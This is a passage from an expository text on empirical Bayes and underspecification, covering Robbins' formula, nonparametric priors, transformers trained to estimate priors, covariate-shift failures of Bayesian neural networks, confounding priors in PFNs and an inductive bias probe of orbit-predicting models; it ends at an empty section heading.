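For some kinds of data, the best estimates can be calculated without working out the prior at all. Robbins showed this for Poisson counts, which arise when events such as insurance claims happen independently at a steady rate. If a policyholder's expected number of claims in a year is θ, the probability of x claims is e^(−θ) θ^x / x!. Across all policyholders, the share with x claims is therefore

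f(x) = ∫ (e^(−θ) θ^x / x!) g(θ) dθ.

The posterior mean of θ is the same integral with an extra factor of θ, divided by f(x). But θ × θ^x / x! equals (x + 1) × θ^(x+1) / (x + 1)!, so the extra factor turns the integral for x claims into x + 1 times the integral for x + 1 claims. Hence

E[θ | x] = (x + 1) f(x + 1) / f(x).

The prior g has disappeared from the right-hand side, and the f's are frequencies that anyone can count.

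*Quasi-Bayes empirical Bayes estimation of sums of random variables* (2026) reanalyses the classic application, one year of claims at a European car insurer. Of 9,461 policyholders, 7,840 made no claims, 1,317 made one, 239 made two and 65 made more. The formula gives an expected 1,317/7,840 = 0.168 claims a year in future for someone who made none, and 2 × 239/1,317 = 0.363 for someone who made one. The second estimate is far below one because most people who made a single claim were unlucky rather than bad drivers.

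The formula can also test a learner whose prior is unknown. For example, a learner with an exponential prior whose mean is one claim a year would estimate 0.5 after no claims and 1.0 after one. The insurer can see from its own table that both estimates are nearly three times too high, without knowing the learner's prior.

The formula's weakness is that it relies on the counts for just two values of x. One policyholder made seven claims and nobody made eight, so that policyholder's estimated rate is 8 × 0/1 = 0.

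### Estimating the prior itself

The alternative is to estimate g first and then apply Bayes' theorem. Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimates g without assuming its shape. The estimate is whichever of all possible distributions of θ gives the observed data the highest probability. Simar (1976) developed the method for Poisson counts in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of a Compound Poisson Process*, with a numerical example from insurance.

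The solution usually puts all its probability on a few values. For example, a prior with three rates fits the insurance counts well. It assigns 76.3% of policyholders a rate of 0.089 claims a year, 23.3% a rate of 0.58, and 0.4% a rate of 3.2. It predicts that 7,840 people make no claims, 1,309 make one, 242 make two, and 71 make more. The table compares this prior's estimates with those from Robbins' formula.

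| Claims in the year | Policyholders | Robbins' formula | Three-rate prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 1,317 | 0.363 | 0.369 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 |

The two methods agree where there are many policyholders. The three-rate prior also gives a sensible answer for the person with seven claims, because the whole table helps determine it.

An explicit prior also supports more kinds of inference. *Hierarchical Bayes Modeling for Large-Scale Inference* (Yekutieli and Weinstein, 2019) points out that methods based only on f are of little use for finding an interval for θ or deciding whether θ is positive. Estimating g makes both straightforward.

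Estimating the prior can also reduce noise. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years, asked how many new species he would find in a third. He had caught 118 species exactly once and 74 exactly twice. A method that uses only counts like these predicts 45.2 new species with a standard error of 9.3. Efron estimated a smooth prior for how often each species is caught, and got 47.6 with a standard error of 4.4. Part of that precision comes from assuming the prior is smooth.

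A prior can give excellent estimates and still describe the population poorly. Efron simulated 3,200 true values from a smooth, hump-shaped distribution and added measurement error to each. A very flexible estimate of the prior, close to nonparametric maximum likelihood, put almost all its probability on three points. Estimates made with this prior had an average squared error only 0.006 above the 0.489 that the best possible rule would achieve. But the posterior for any one case would also put almost all its probability on those three points, which is useless as a statement of uncertainty.

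The estimated prior is itself uncertain, and treating it as known makes posterior intervals too narrow. Efron corrects for this by simulating new datasets from the fitted model, estimating a prior from each, and averaging the results. In the same example, the correction made the prior 55% wider with 15 cases, 27% wider with 50, and 4% wider with 400.

### Transformers trained to do empirical Bayes

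Nonparametric maximum likelihood requires solving a new optimization problem for every dataset, which can be slow. Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025), in *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, trained small transformers to produce the estimates in one pass. They trained each network on synthetic data, as with a PFN, but drew every dataset from a different prior.

For each training dataset, a program chose a distribution of rates between 0 and 50, drew 512 rates from it, and generated a Poisson count from each rate. The network received only the counts and learned to estimate the rates with the smallest squared error. The program chose the distributions in two ways. One passed uniform random numbers through small neural networks with random weights and mixed four of the results. The other was a Dirichlet process, in which each new rate is either copied from an earlier one or drawn fresh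 from between 0 and 50. The two main networks had 18 and 24 layers but only about 25,600 parameters each. They had no information about the order of the counts, which doesn't matter here.

Teh and colleagues compared the networks with five other methods:

- using each count as its own estimate
- the Bayes estimate for the hardest prior between 0 and 50, the one under which even the best estimates have the largest error
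- Robbins' formula
- nonparametric maximum likelihood
- a faster method that forces larger counts to have larger estimates

They scored each method by its regret, the amount by which its average squared error exceeds that of a Bayesian who knows the true prior.

With 512 counts from the first kind of training distribution, both networks had clearly lower regret than all the other methods. On a kind of distribution they were not trained on, with random weights on an evenly spaced grid of rates, their regret was at most half that of maximum likelihood, even with 1,024 or 2,048 counts. Maximum likelihood did better than the networks on the hardest prior with 2,048 counts. It took about a hundred times as long as they did.

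On real data, the methods predicted hockey players' goals in one season from their goals in the previous season, baseball players' hits from the first fifth or sixth of a season, and word frequencies in books from roughly the first 2,000 words. The table shows how much each method reduced the root-mean-square error compared with scaling up the observed count.

| Data | Robbins' formula | Maximum likelihood | 18 layers | 24 layers |
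|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey, all players | −30.6% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Hockey, defenders | −19.5% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Baseball, batting | −32.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Baseball, pitching | −21.7% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Books | −4.6% | 10.8% | 10.4% | 11.4% |

Robbins' formula did worse than using no prior, because these datasets have few cases at many of the counts. The networks' advantage over maximum likelihood was small and not statistically clear for hockey players as a whole, and on the books the 18-layer network did worse. The tests also check only the predictions, not the model behind them. A player's form and playing time change between seasons, so even a perfect prior for scoring rates would leave large errors.

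### Why the training priors did not have to match

The networks did as well as a method that fits a prior to the hockey players themselves, even though nobody designed the training distributions to resemble those players. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a prior over priors, which first draws a distribution G and then draws the true value for each case from G. A Bayesian who starts with this prior learns about G from all the cases together, then uses what she has learned to estimate each one.

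In the factory example, suppose a learner initially assigns a probability of one in a million to defect rates following Beta(1,9), and the rest to Beta(2,2). If it inspects ten parts per factory, the odds typically move to about 2 to 1 in favour of Beta(1,9) after ten factories and to several million to one after twenty. If all ten parts from a factory are clean, the learner estimates a defect rate of 14% if that factory is the first it inspects, but 5% if it is the twenty-first.

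This concentration of the posterior around the truth is called posterior contraction. It makes the initial odds nearly irrelevant once there are enough cases, provided the learner did not give the truth zero probability.

Cannella and colleagues prove a general result for Poisson rates between 0 and a known maximum A. Their prior over priors draws k rates uniformly from that range and gives them random weights that add up to 1, with every set of weights equally likely. For n cases, k is a constant times log n / log log n, rounded up. If the constant is large enough, the exact Bayes estimate has a regret of at most

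C (log n)³ / (n (log log n)²)

for every possible true distribution of rates in the range. The constant C depends only on A and the constant in k. No method can guarantee a regret that shrinks faster than (log n)² / (n (log log n)²), so this very simple prior comes within a factor of about log n of the best possible guarantee. Cannella and colleagues call such a prior universal.

Many other priors over priors are universal as well. The proof requires the prior to be "thick", meaning that it puts enough probability near the truth. More exactly, for every true distribution G₀ there must be a distribution G that satisfies two conditions:

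1. The counts that G and G₀ predict differ by at most δ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event.
2. The prior gives probability at least e^(−E(δ, r)) to distributions whose predicted counts are within r² of G's in chi-squared divergence, another measure of difference.

The function E describes how thinly the prior spreads its probability. If E(1/n², r) is at most nr², the regret is at most

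(C log n / (n log log n)) × (log n / log log n + nr²).

The probability near the truth can therefore be as small as e^(−nr²). Such a small probability is enough because the evidence against a wrong distribution also grows exponentially with the number of cases, as it did for the factories.

Two distributions are close in this sense if they predict almost the same counts. Quite different priors can meet this condition, as Efron's three-point fit shows. The theorem therefore guarantees good estimates of the rates, but it does not guarantee that 90% posterior intervals contain the true rate 90% of the time.

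### Does the transformer compute the Bayes estimate?

The theorem is about an exact Bayesian calculation, and Cannella and colleagues assume that a trained transformer comes close to it. They tested this assumption by training networks on priors over only two, five or ten distributions, where the exact answer is easy to compute. They chose cases where the exact Bayes estimate has a large regret on some of these distributions. The networks' outputs differed from the exact estimate by much less than that regret, so the networks reproduced its errors too. This is good evidence for small problems, but the prior in the theorem covers infinitely many distributions.

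They also trained a network on the simple universal prior, with 512 counts per dataset and ten random rates between 0 and 50. The network had lower regret than maximum likelihood on two other kinds of distribution. Its regret kept falling as datasets grew beyond 512 counts, but eventually leveled off.

The levelling off happens because these transformers respond only to the share of each value in a dataset, not to the dataset's size. This is because they have no information about position and their attention averages over the input. If a user enters the same 512 counts four times, each count gets the same estimate as before. A network trained on 512 counts and given 2,048 therefore treats each one as a quarter of a count. In the tests, the network's outputs were closest to those of a Bayesian who discounts the data by this factor. This discounting is the opposite of the counting bug in the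 factory example, and it makes the network learn more slowly from extra data than it should.

### When the prior still has to match

A broad prior does not need to match the world if the learner sees many parallel cases, because the cases will correct it. With few cases, the prior has to be right from the start. In the factory example, the learner that started with million-to-one odds against the truth was as badly wrong at the first factory as one that had never considered Beta(1,9).

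The number of cases needed depends on the problem. Efron got useful results from as few as 15 in his simulation with a smooth prior. The universal-prior theorem doesn't give a number, because its constant C could be large, and the bound may be too loose to be useful for small n. A user who asks a language model about a single factory provides no parallel cases, so the model's answer depends on the prior it already has.

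Calibration on the first few cases depends on whether the prior over priors is calibrated. Checking this would require knowing how often different kinds of populations occur, such as how often an industry's defect rates look like Beta(1,9) rather than Beta(2,2). A tester would need data from many industries, which is harder to collect than data from many factories.

### Do the cases belong together?

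All these methods assume that the true values come from one population. Suppose half the factories make screws, with defect rates that follow Beta(1,19), and half make valves, with rates that follow Beta(3,17). The pooled defect counts have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 1.5, from which the method of moments gives Beta(1.25, 11.25). After ten clean parts, this prior gives an estimated defect rate of 5.6%, but the correct estimate is 3.3% for a screw factory and 10% for a valve factory.

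The problem is hard to detect in the pooled counts. The pooled prior predicts that 45.4% of batches are clean, and the actual share is 46.0%, so an inspector checking that share would need data from tens of thousands of factories to detect the difference. Splitting the factories by product makes the problem easy to detect, because screws average 0.5 defects and valves average 1.5. A hundred factories of each kind would be more than enough. The test works only if the inspector thinks to split by product and has recorded which product each factory makes.

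Narrower sets of comparable cases give less precise estimates, as Efron shows with brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others. At each of 15,443 locations, a score measured the difference between the two groups of children, with an error of standard deviation 1. One location had a score of 2.3 after an adjustment for its distance from the back of the brain. Its expected true difference was 0.56 with a prior estimated from all the other locations, 1.15 with only locations at similar distances, and 1.32 with only the 186 at the same distance. The standard error of these estimates rose from 0.04 to 0.15 as the set of locations shrank. Efron concludes that choosing comparable cases is partly a scientific question that statistics alone cannot settle.

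The choice matters less to someone who cares only about the total error. Robbins proved, as Yekutieli and Weinstein explain, that if one rule has to turn each observation into an estimate, the rule with the smallest average error is the Bayes rule whose prior is the distribution of true values in the dataset. This result doesn't assume that the true values are random. Efron notes that an insurer could therefore pool traffic accidents with flood claims and still reduce its average error. But the pooled prior would be a bad basis for estimating a particular customer's chance of having an accident.

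### A case from another population

Suppose an inspector has learned Beta(1,9) from a thousand established factories and then visits a production line in its first week, where defect rates follow Beta(2,2). If five of ten parts are defective, she estimates a rate of 6/20, or 30%, while the right answer is 7/14, or 50%. Her prior is now miscalibrated, and the thousand factories have made her more confident in it. A transformer that receives one such line among 511 established factories would make much the same mistake. The universal-prior theorem doesn't cover this situation because it assumes that all the cases come from one distribution.

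Efron describes a partial safeguard that lets the estimate for an unusual case depart from the learned prior. The inspector gives 95% probability to her learned prior and 5% to a much broader one, such as a uniform distribution. Five defects in ten are 6.5 times as likely under the uniform prior as under the learned one, so the probability that this line is different rises to 26% and her estimate of its defect rate rises to 35%. With seven defects in ten, the probability rises to 73% and the estimate to 59%, compared with 40% from Beta(1,9) alone.

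The safeguard works only if the new data looks unusual. If the first ten parts have no defects, the probability that the line is different falls from 5% to 1%, and the inspector estimates a defect rate of about 5% when the right answer is 14%.

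## Finding the assumptions that training data cannot correct

More parts from the new production line would eventually have corrected the inspector's estimate. But a model can also contain assumptions that no amount of training data would correct, because they don't affect any prediction under the training conditions. They start to affect predictions when the conditions change.

### A weight that keeps its prior

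Suppose an engineer predicts how far a part will deviate from its intended size with the formula

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise,

where x₁ is the speed of the machine and x₂ is the amount of recycled metal in the part. The two weights have independent bell-curve priors with mean 0 and variance 1. No part in the training data contains recycled metal, so x₂ is always 0 and the term w₂x₂ vanishes, whatever w₂ is. The likelihood therefore depends only on w₁, and Bayes' theorem gives

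p(w₁, w₂ | y) = p(w₁ | y) p(w₂).

The posterior for w₂ equals its prior. A million parts would determine w₁ almost exactly but leave the distribution for w₂ unchanged. Statisticians say that the data do not identify w₂.

For a part with x₂ = 3, the prediction includes 3w₂, which adds a variance of 3² × 1 = 9. If the engineer had chosen a prior variance of 4 instead of 1, the added variance would be 36, but both versions would make the same predictions for every part without recycled metal.

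If all the data have x₂ = 0, the earlier checks cannot show which version is right. The prior for w₂ does not affect the probability of the data, so the marginal likelihood, the predictive checks and the scores on held-out parts are the same for every choice of that prior. Empirical Bayes fails too, even with data from thousands of products. If w₂ varies between products with a standard deviation of 5, the engineer's model could pass every test on parts without recycled metal, but at x₂ = 3 its 90% intervals for the metal's effect would contain the true effect only 26% of the time.

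Sometimes the data only appear to give information about w₂. If the prior correlation between the two weights is 0.8 and the data show that w₁ is 1.5, the posterior mean of w₂ moves to 1.2 and its variance falls to 0.36. Both changes come entirely from the assumed correlation, which we cannot test using data with x₂ = 0.

### Blank pixels

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in neural networks. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, some pixels near the edge are black in every training picture. Black has the value zero, so the weights that multiply these pixels don't affect the training predictions and keep their prior distribution. More generally, whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relation, such as one pixel always equalling another, some combination of the first-layer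 weights keeps its prior distribution.

The table compares the accuracy of ordinary training with that of Bayesian averaging, for a small, fully connected network on MNIST. The Bayesian average combines the predictions of Bayesian neural networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that takes a lot of computation but samples closely from the true posterior.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Bayesian average |
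|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Random noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Brightened | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Rescaled | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Striped | 34.1% | 34.8% |

The contrast was similar for a larger network, ResNet-20, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate on ordinary photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones it scored 44%, against 69% for ordinary training.

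To test their explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to the MNIST pictures only in certain directions (combinations of pixels). Noise in the 50 directions in which the training pictures varied least reduced the Bayesian average's accuracy but hardly affected the ordinary network's. The two were similarly robust to noise in the 50 directions with the most variation. The sampled weights for the low-variation directions also followed the prior almost exactly, as the theory predicts.

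In the engineer's linear model, an unidentified weight widens the interval but does not shift the average prediction, because positive and negative values of w₂ cancel. They do not cancel in a neural network, because a common type of unit outputs max(0, w₂x₂), which turns every negative value into zero. With a standard normal prior on w₂, the unit's average output is 0 when x₂ = 0 and about 1.2 when x₂ = 3. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training.

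Ordinary training is less affected because weight decay drives the weights on blank pixels to zero, so those pixels don't affect the network's output. Even without weight decay, these weights stay near their initial values, which are usually small. In a fully connected network trained without weight decay, larger initial weights made most corruptions more harmful.

Ordinary training has no extra information about the blank pixels. It assumes that they don't matter, which is a good assumption when they later contain noise. In the engineer's case, the model would likewise assume that recycled metal has no effect, with no warning that this was a guess.

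Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that makes a similar assumption for Bayesian neural networks. They calculate the covariance matrix Σ of the training inputs, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction. They then give the first-layer weights a Gaussian prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Weights along directions in which the training inputs never vary get a variance of only ε. In the engineer's model, the variance added at x₂ = 3 would fall from 9 to 9ε.

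With this prior, a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy MNIST pictures rose from 32.7% to 58.3%. The prior helped little with brightened or foggy pictures, so a second one was designed for them, which keeps the sum of the weights in each image filter near zero. The first prior can also do harm, because how much an input varied in training is an imperfect guide to how much it should matter later. In one test, ten pixels revealed the correct digit during training but not afterwards. Those pixels varied a great deal in training, so the prior allowed them large weights, and a fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 87.0%.

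A small dataset creates the same problem because many directions happen not to vary in it. With 50 training pictures, the Bayesian average scored 53.4% on ordinary MNIST digits, while ordinary training scored 66.4%. With 1,000 pictures, both scored about 90%.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Arbitrary choices can affect which one it returns.

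One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts show only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. But at the peak of the epidemic, 30% of the population is infected in the first case and 4.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. A study of how long patients stay infectious would be much more useful than more early case counts.

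They then looked for the same problem in large networks by training copies that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. A larger classifier, pretrained on about 300 million images, was much more accurate on corrupted photographs, but its accuracy still varied from copy to copy about twenty times as much on low-contrast photographs as on ordinary ones.

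The other example uses BERT, a language model from 2018. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models gave ratings that correlated with people's at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between this gender association and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across models. A model could therefore rate sentences accurately without relying heavily on gender stereotypes, but the training data did not ensure that it would.

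If the training data had favoured the wrong behaviour, all the copies should have shown it to a similar degree. Disagreement between copies is therefore good evidence that the data don't determine the behaviour, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they do. For example, if the engineer trained fifty models with weight decay, all of them would set w₂ to zero and agree that recycled metal has no effect. D'Amour and colleagues say that their method underestimates the problem, because they mostly varied only the seed and not, for example, the optimizer or the batch size.

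One remedy is to add a requirement for choosing among the equally accurate models. D'Amour and colleagues studied a system that predicts kidney injury from hospital records and found that it relied partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's health. A version trained without the time of day was just as accurate on ordinary test data.

Later studies of language models have mixed results. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares small models of five sizes, each trained with ten seeds, and finds that training generally proceeds very consistently across seeds, apart from some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. After diverging, the larger models became more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones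 never did. Predictions also converged more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones, as one would expect if scarce data leave more to chance.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) gives the strongest recent evidence of underspecification. It compares 278 models that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, and that were then fine-tuned on a new task. Among models whose final pretraining losses lay within a 5% band, generalization after fine-tuning varied 7.2-fold. Models that never generalized beyond the fine-tuning conditions still fitted the task within those conditions as well as models that did generalize. When seven of the pretrained models were fine-tuned with fourteen seeds each, generalization varied much only in the borderline cases, so most of the difference came from pretraining.

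Variation between seeds makes it harder to compare training methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations based on medical imaging to show that this variation raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another. If only one copy of each model is tested, the difference in their results may be due only to their seeds.

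### Broad priors that are narrow about one quantity

The engineer chose the prior for w₂ directly. In a larger model, the prior on the quantity of interest is often implied by the priors on everything else. This implied prior can be very narrow even if all the others are broad.

Suppose a learner gives each of 1,000 factories an independent uniform prior for its defect rate. Although each prior is broad, together they imply a narrow prior for the average defect rate, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points. The learner then inspects one part from each factory and finds that 100 of the 1,000 parts are defective. It estimates a defect rate of one third for each factory with a sound part and two thirds for each factory with a defective one. Its estimate of the average is therefore 36.7%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 38%, although only 10% of the parts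 were defective. If 10% were again defective, inspecting one part from each of a million factories would give the same wrong estimate with a narrower interval.

A similar problem affects PFNs that estimate the effects of treatments. Suppose half of a company's machines are old, and the company tries a new lubricant mostly on those.

| Machines | Share given the lubricant | Defect rate without it | Defect rate with it |
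|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| New | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The lubricant lowers the defect rate by 4 points on both kinds of machine. But the average defect rate is 13.2% for machines with the lubricant and 8.8% for machines without it, so a simple comparison suggests that the lubricant raises the rate by 4.4 points. Machine age is a confounder, a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

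Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, measure confounding as

Δ = average treatment effect − simple difference between the groups.

For the lubricant, Δ is −4 − 4.4 = −8.4 points. To find the prior for Δ that PFNs get from their training data, Melnychuk and colleagues drew 512 synthetic datasets, each with 10,000 cases, from the training distributions of three networks: TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM. TabPFN's distribution does not include treatments, so the researchers added some in the same style. They scaled the outcomes to a standard deviation of 1 and calculated Δ for each dataset. For all three networks, Δ clustered around zero.

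The assumption that confounding is rare was unintended. It can arise when a program draws the rule for who gets the treatment separately from the rule for the outcome, because the two rules seldom depend strongly on the same features. In a simple version, each rule is a weighted sum of d features, with weights in a random direction. The overlap between the two directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.1 with 100 features. For the PFNs, the spread of Δ was narrow throughout, but adding features hardly changed it.

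*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) describes the same effect in problems with missing data. Statisticians often model the outcomes separately from the process that determines which outcomes are missing. In models with many parameters, this can produce a prior that assigns nearly all its probability to the missing cases not differing systematically from the observed ones. *The How and Why of Bayesian Nonparametric Causal Inference* (Linero and Antonelli, 2021) calls this "prior dogmatism" and warns that the data may be unable to overcome it.

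Unlike the effect of recycled metal, the lubricant's effect is identified, because the company recorded the age of every machine. A few hundred cases would correct most priors if there were only two kinds of machine, but correction can be much slower with dozens of features that interact in unknown ways. Melnychuk and colleagues explain that the resulting bias may never disappear, or may shrink more slowly than 1/√n, the usual rate at which intervals narrow as the number of cases n grows. If sixteen times as much data halves the bias but cuts the interval to a quarter of its width, the interval from the larger dataset is more likely to miss the truth.

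### Correcting the confounding bias

Melnychuk and colleagues correct the estimate after the PFN has produced it, without retraining the network. Let μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) be the predicted outcomes with and without treatment for a case with features x, and let π(x) be the predicted probability that such a case gets the treatment. The uncorrected estimate is the average of μ₁(x) − μ₀(x). The correction adds the average, over all cases, of

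- (y − μ₁(x)) / π(x) for each treated case
- −(y − μ₀(x)) / (1 − π(x)) for each untreated case.

Suppose a model ignores the machines' age and always predicts a defect rate of 13.2% with the lubricant and 8.8% without it. Its uncorrected estimate of the lubricant's effect is +4.4 points. For new machines with the lubricant, the prediction is 11.2 points too high. Only a fifth of new machines got the lubricant, so the correction gives each of these errors five times the normal weight, to represent the new machines that did not get it. Over all machines, the errors for those with the lubricant contribute −4.2 points and the errors for those without it another −4.2. The corrected estimate is 4.4 − 8.4 = −4 points, which is the true effect.

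The correction worked here because the treatment probabilities were right, even though the predicted outcomes were badly wrong. It would also work if only the predicted outcomes were right. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors. Melnychuk and colleagues use martingale posteriors to draw many versions of μ₁, μ₀ and π, then correct the estimate from each to get a full posterior for the effect. They prove that the result agrees with a standard non-Bayesian method in large samples if the product of the errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, no treatment probability is too close to 0 or 1, and the functions are not too flexible.

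The test of the correction used TabPFN for all predictions and artificial data with 25 features and strong confounding (Δ of about −0.5). As in simulation-based calibration, each of the 40 runs produced the true effect's percentile in the posterior. The table shows the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these percentiles and that of a uniform distribution, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

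| Training cases | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.875 | 0.865 |
| 500 | 0.855 | 0.340 |
| 1,000 | 0.755 | 0.330 |
| 5,000 | 0.560 | 0.820 |
| 10,000 | 0.305 | 0.870 |

The correction helped a great deal with 500 or 1,000 cases, although calibration was still far from perfect. With 5,000 or more, it did harm. Melnychuk and colleagues attribute this to TabPFN's poor estimates of treatment probabilities near 0 and 1. The correction divides by these probabilities, so small errors in them can have large effects. The uncorrected posteriors improved steadily as the data grew, which suggests that the bias in this experiment was slowly shrinking rather than permanent.

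Results were also mixed on 77 more realistic datasets, which combined real features with simulated outcomes. Most had confounding below 0.25 in size, within the range that is likely under the PFNs' priors, so there was often little to correct. Where the confounding was larger, the correction almost always helped. Knowing roughly how much confounding is typical in the field would therefore help a user decide whether to apply the correction.

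The correction works only for confounders recorded in the data. If the company had not recorded the age of its machines, no amount of data of this kind could reveal the lubricant's true effect, and the corrected estimate would still be +4.4 points.

### Checking each quantity that matters

These examples suggest a procedure for finding such assumptions before a model goes into use:

1. List the quantities that matter in use. The engineer's list should include the predicted size of parts with recycled metal, and the company's should include the effect of the lubricant.
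2. Compute the prior that each quantity inherits, by drawing many explanations from the model's prior and calculating the quantity for each one. For a PFN, this means running the program that generates its training data, as Melnychuk and colleagues did for Δ.
3. Ask which data could move the quantity. Change its prior, refit the model to the same data, and see whether the answer changes.

The second step is harder for an ordinary network, which has no explicit prior to draw from. A tester can instead retrain it with different seeds, initial weight sizes and penalties, and record how much the quantity varies. Varying the penalties matters because copies trained with the same penalty can share an assumption.

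In the engineer's case, raising the prior variance of w₂ from 1 to 4 changes nothing at x₂ = 0 but quadruples the added variance at x₂ = 3, so the existing data cannot settle the question. A single test part with x₂ = 3 would nearly settle it. If w₁ is already known and the noise variance is 1, that part reduces the added variance from 9 to 0.9 under the first prior, and from 36 to 0.97 under the second. Testing 10,000 parts with traces of recycled metal (a standard deviation of 0.01 in x₂) would reduce it only from 9 to 4.5 under the first prior.

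The company could assign the lubricant to machines at random. The two groups would then differ only by chance, even in unrecorded features, so a prior concentrated near zero confounding would be correct. If the engineer cannot get a test part, she can report predictions under several priors for w₂, or use the model only for parts without recycled metal.

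## Testing how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar conditions

The engineer could take precautions because she knew that recycled metal was missing from her data. People who use larger models rarely know everything that might change. They can still study how a model extrapolates by testing it on new tasks or conditions for which they already have the answers.

### The inductive bias probe

Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's laws give the same orbits, but they also answer questions that Kepler's geometry can't, such as how strong the force on a planet is. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's laws. Their inductive bias probe tests whether a trained model extrapolates by a proposed law:

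1. Work out which state the law assigns to each input. Under Newton's laws, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies.
2. Create many small datasets whose outputs depend only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' predictions for other inputs.

The law usually allows several extrapolations from a small dataset, so the tester compares each copy's predictions across inputs instead of scoring their accuracy. Each copy should give the same prediction for two inputs in the same state, and the copies should often give different predictions for inputs in different states. For the factory learner, the state would be the numbers of parts and defects, so a model that distinguished "defective, sound" from "sound, defective" would do badly. The second requirement is necessary because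 a model that gave every input the same prediction would meet the first.

When the outputs are numbers, the similarity of two inputs x and x′ is

I(x, x′) = − average of (m(x) − m(x′))²,

where m(x) is a copy's prediction and the average covers all the copies. Vafa and colleagues calculate the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and plot one against the other. Like a calibration curve, the plot should follow the diagonal. But the tester chooses the small datasets, so a perfect plot would show only that the model extrapolates by the state. It would not show that the model's prior matches how often different tasks occur.

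### Good orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than if it had assumed the planets stood still.

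The probe used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, which should be proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it further on thousands of other systems and had a program search for a short formula that matched its predictions. Five searches on different samples gave five wrong formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure found the correct law all five times for a model that received the true state.

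Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same set of test systems, and a formula search on inaccurate predictions can easily return a different formula each time. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the network did not use Newton's law than that it used five other laws.

They ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them. The models had to estimate the force at the remaining positions, and most of their estimates were poor. The models were not told that the numbers were forces, and they are now well behind the best models, so this test is weak evidence about current systems.

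The probe can also miss useful learning. A transformer trained on the board game Othello nearly always predicted legal moves, but this training did not improve its probe scores, where 1 is perfect. Its score for treating identical boards alike stayed at about 0.7, and its score for distinguishing different boards fell from 0.84 to 0.62. It tended not to distinguish boards that allow the same next moves. Yet the same training raised its accuracy on a new task, judging which player had more pieces, from 75% to 96%.

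### Does fine-tuning destroy what the probe measures?

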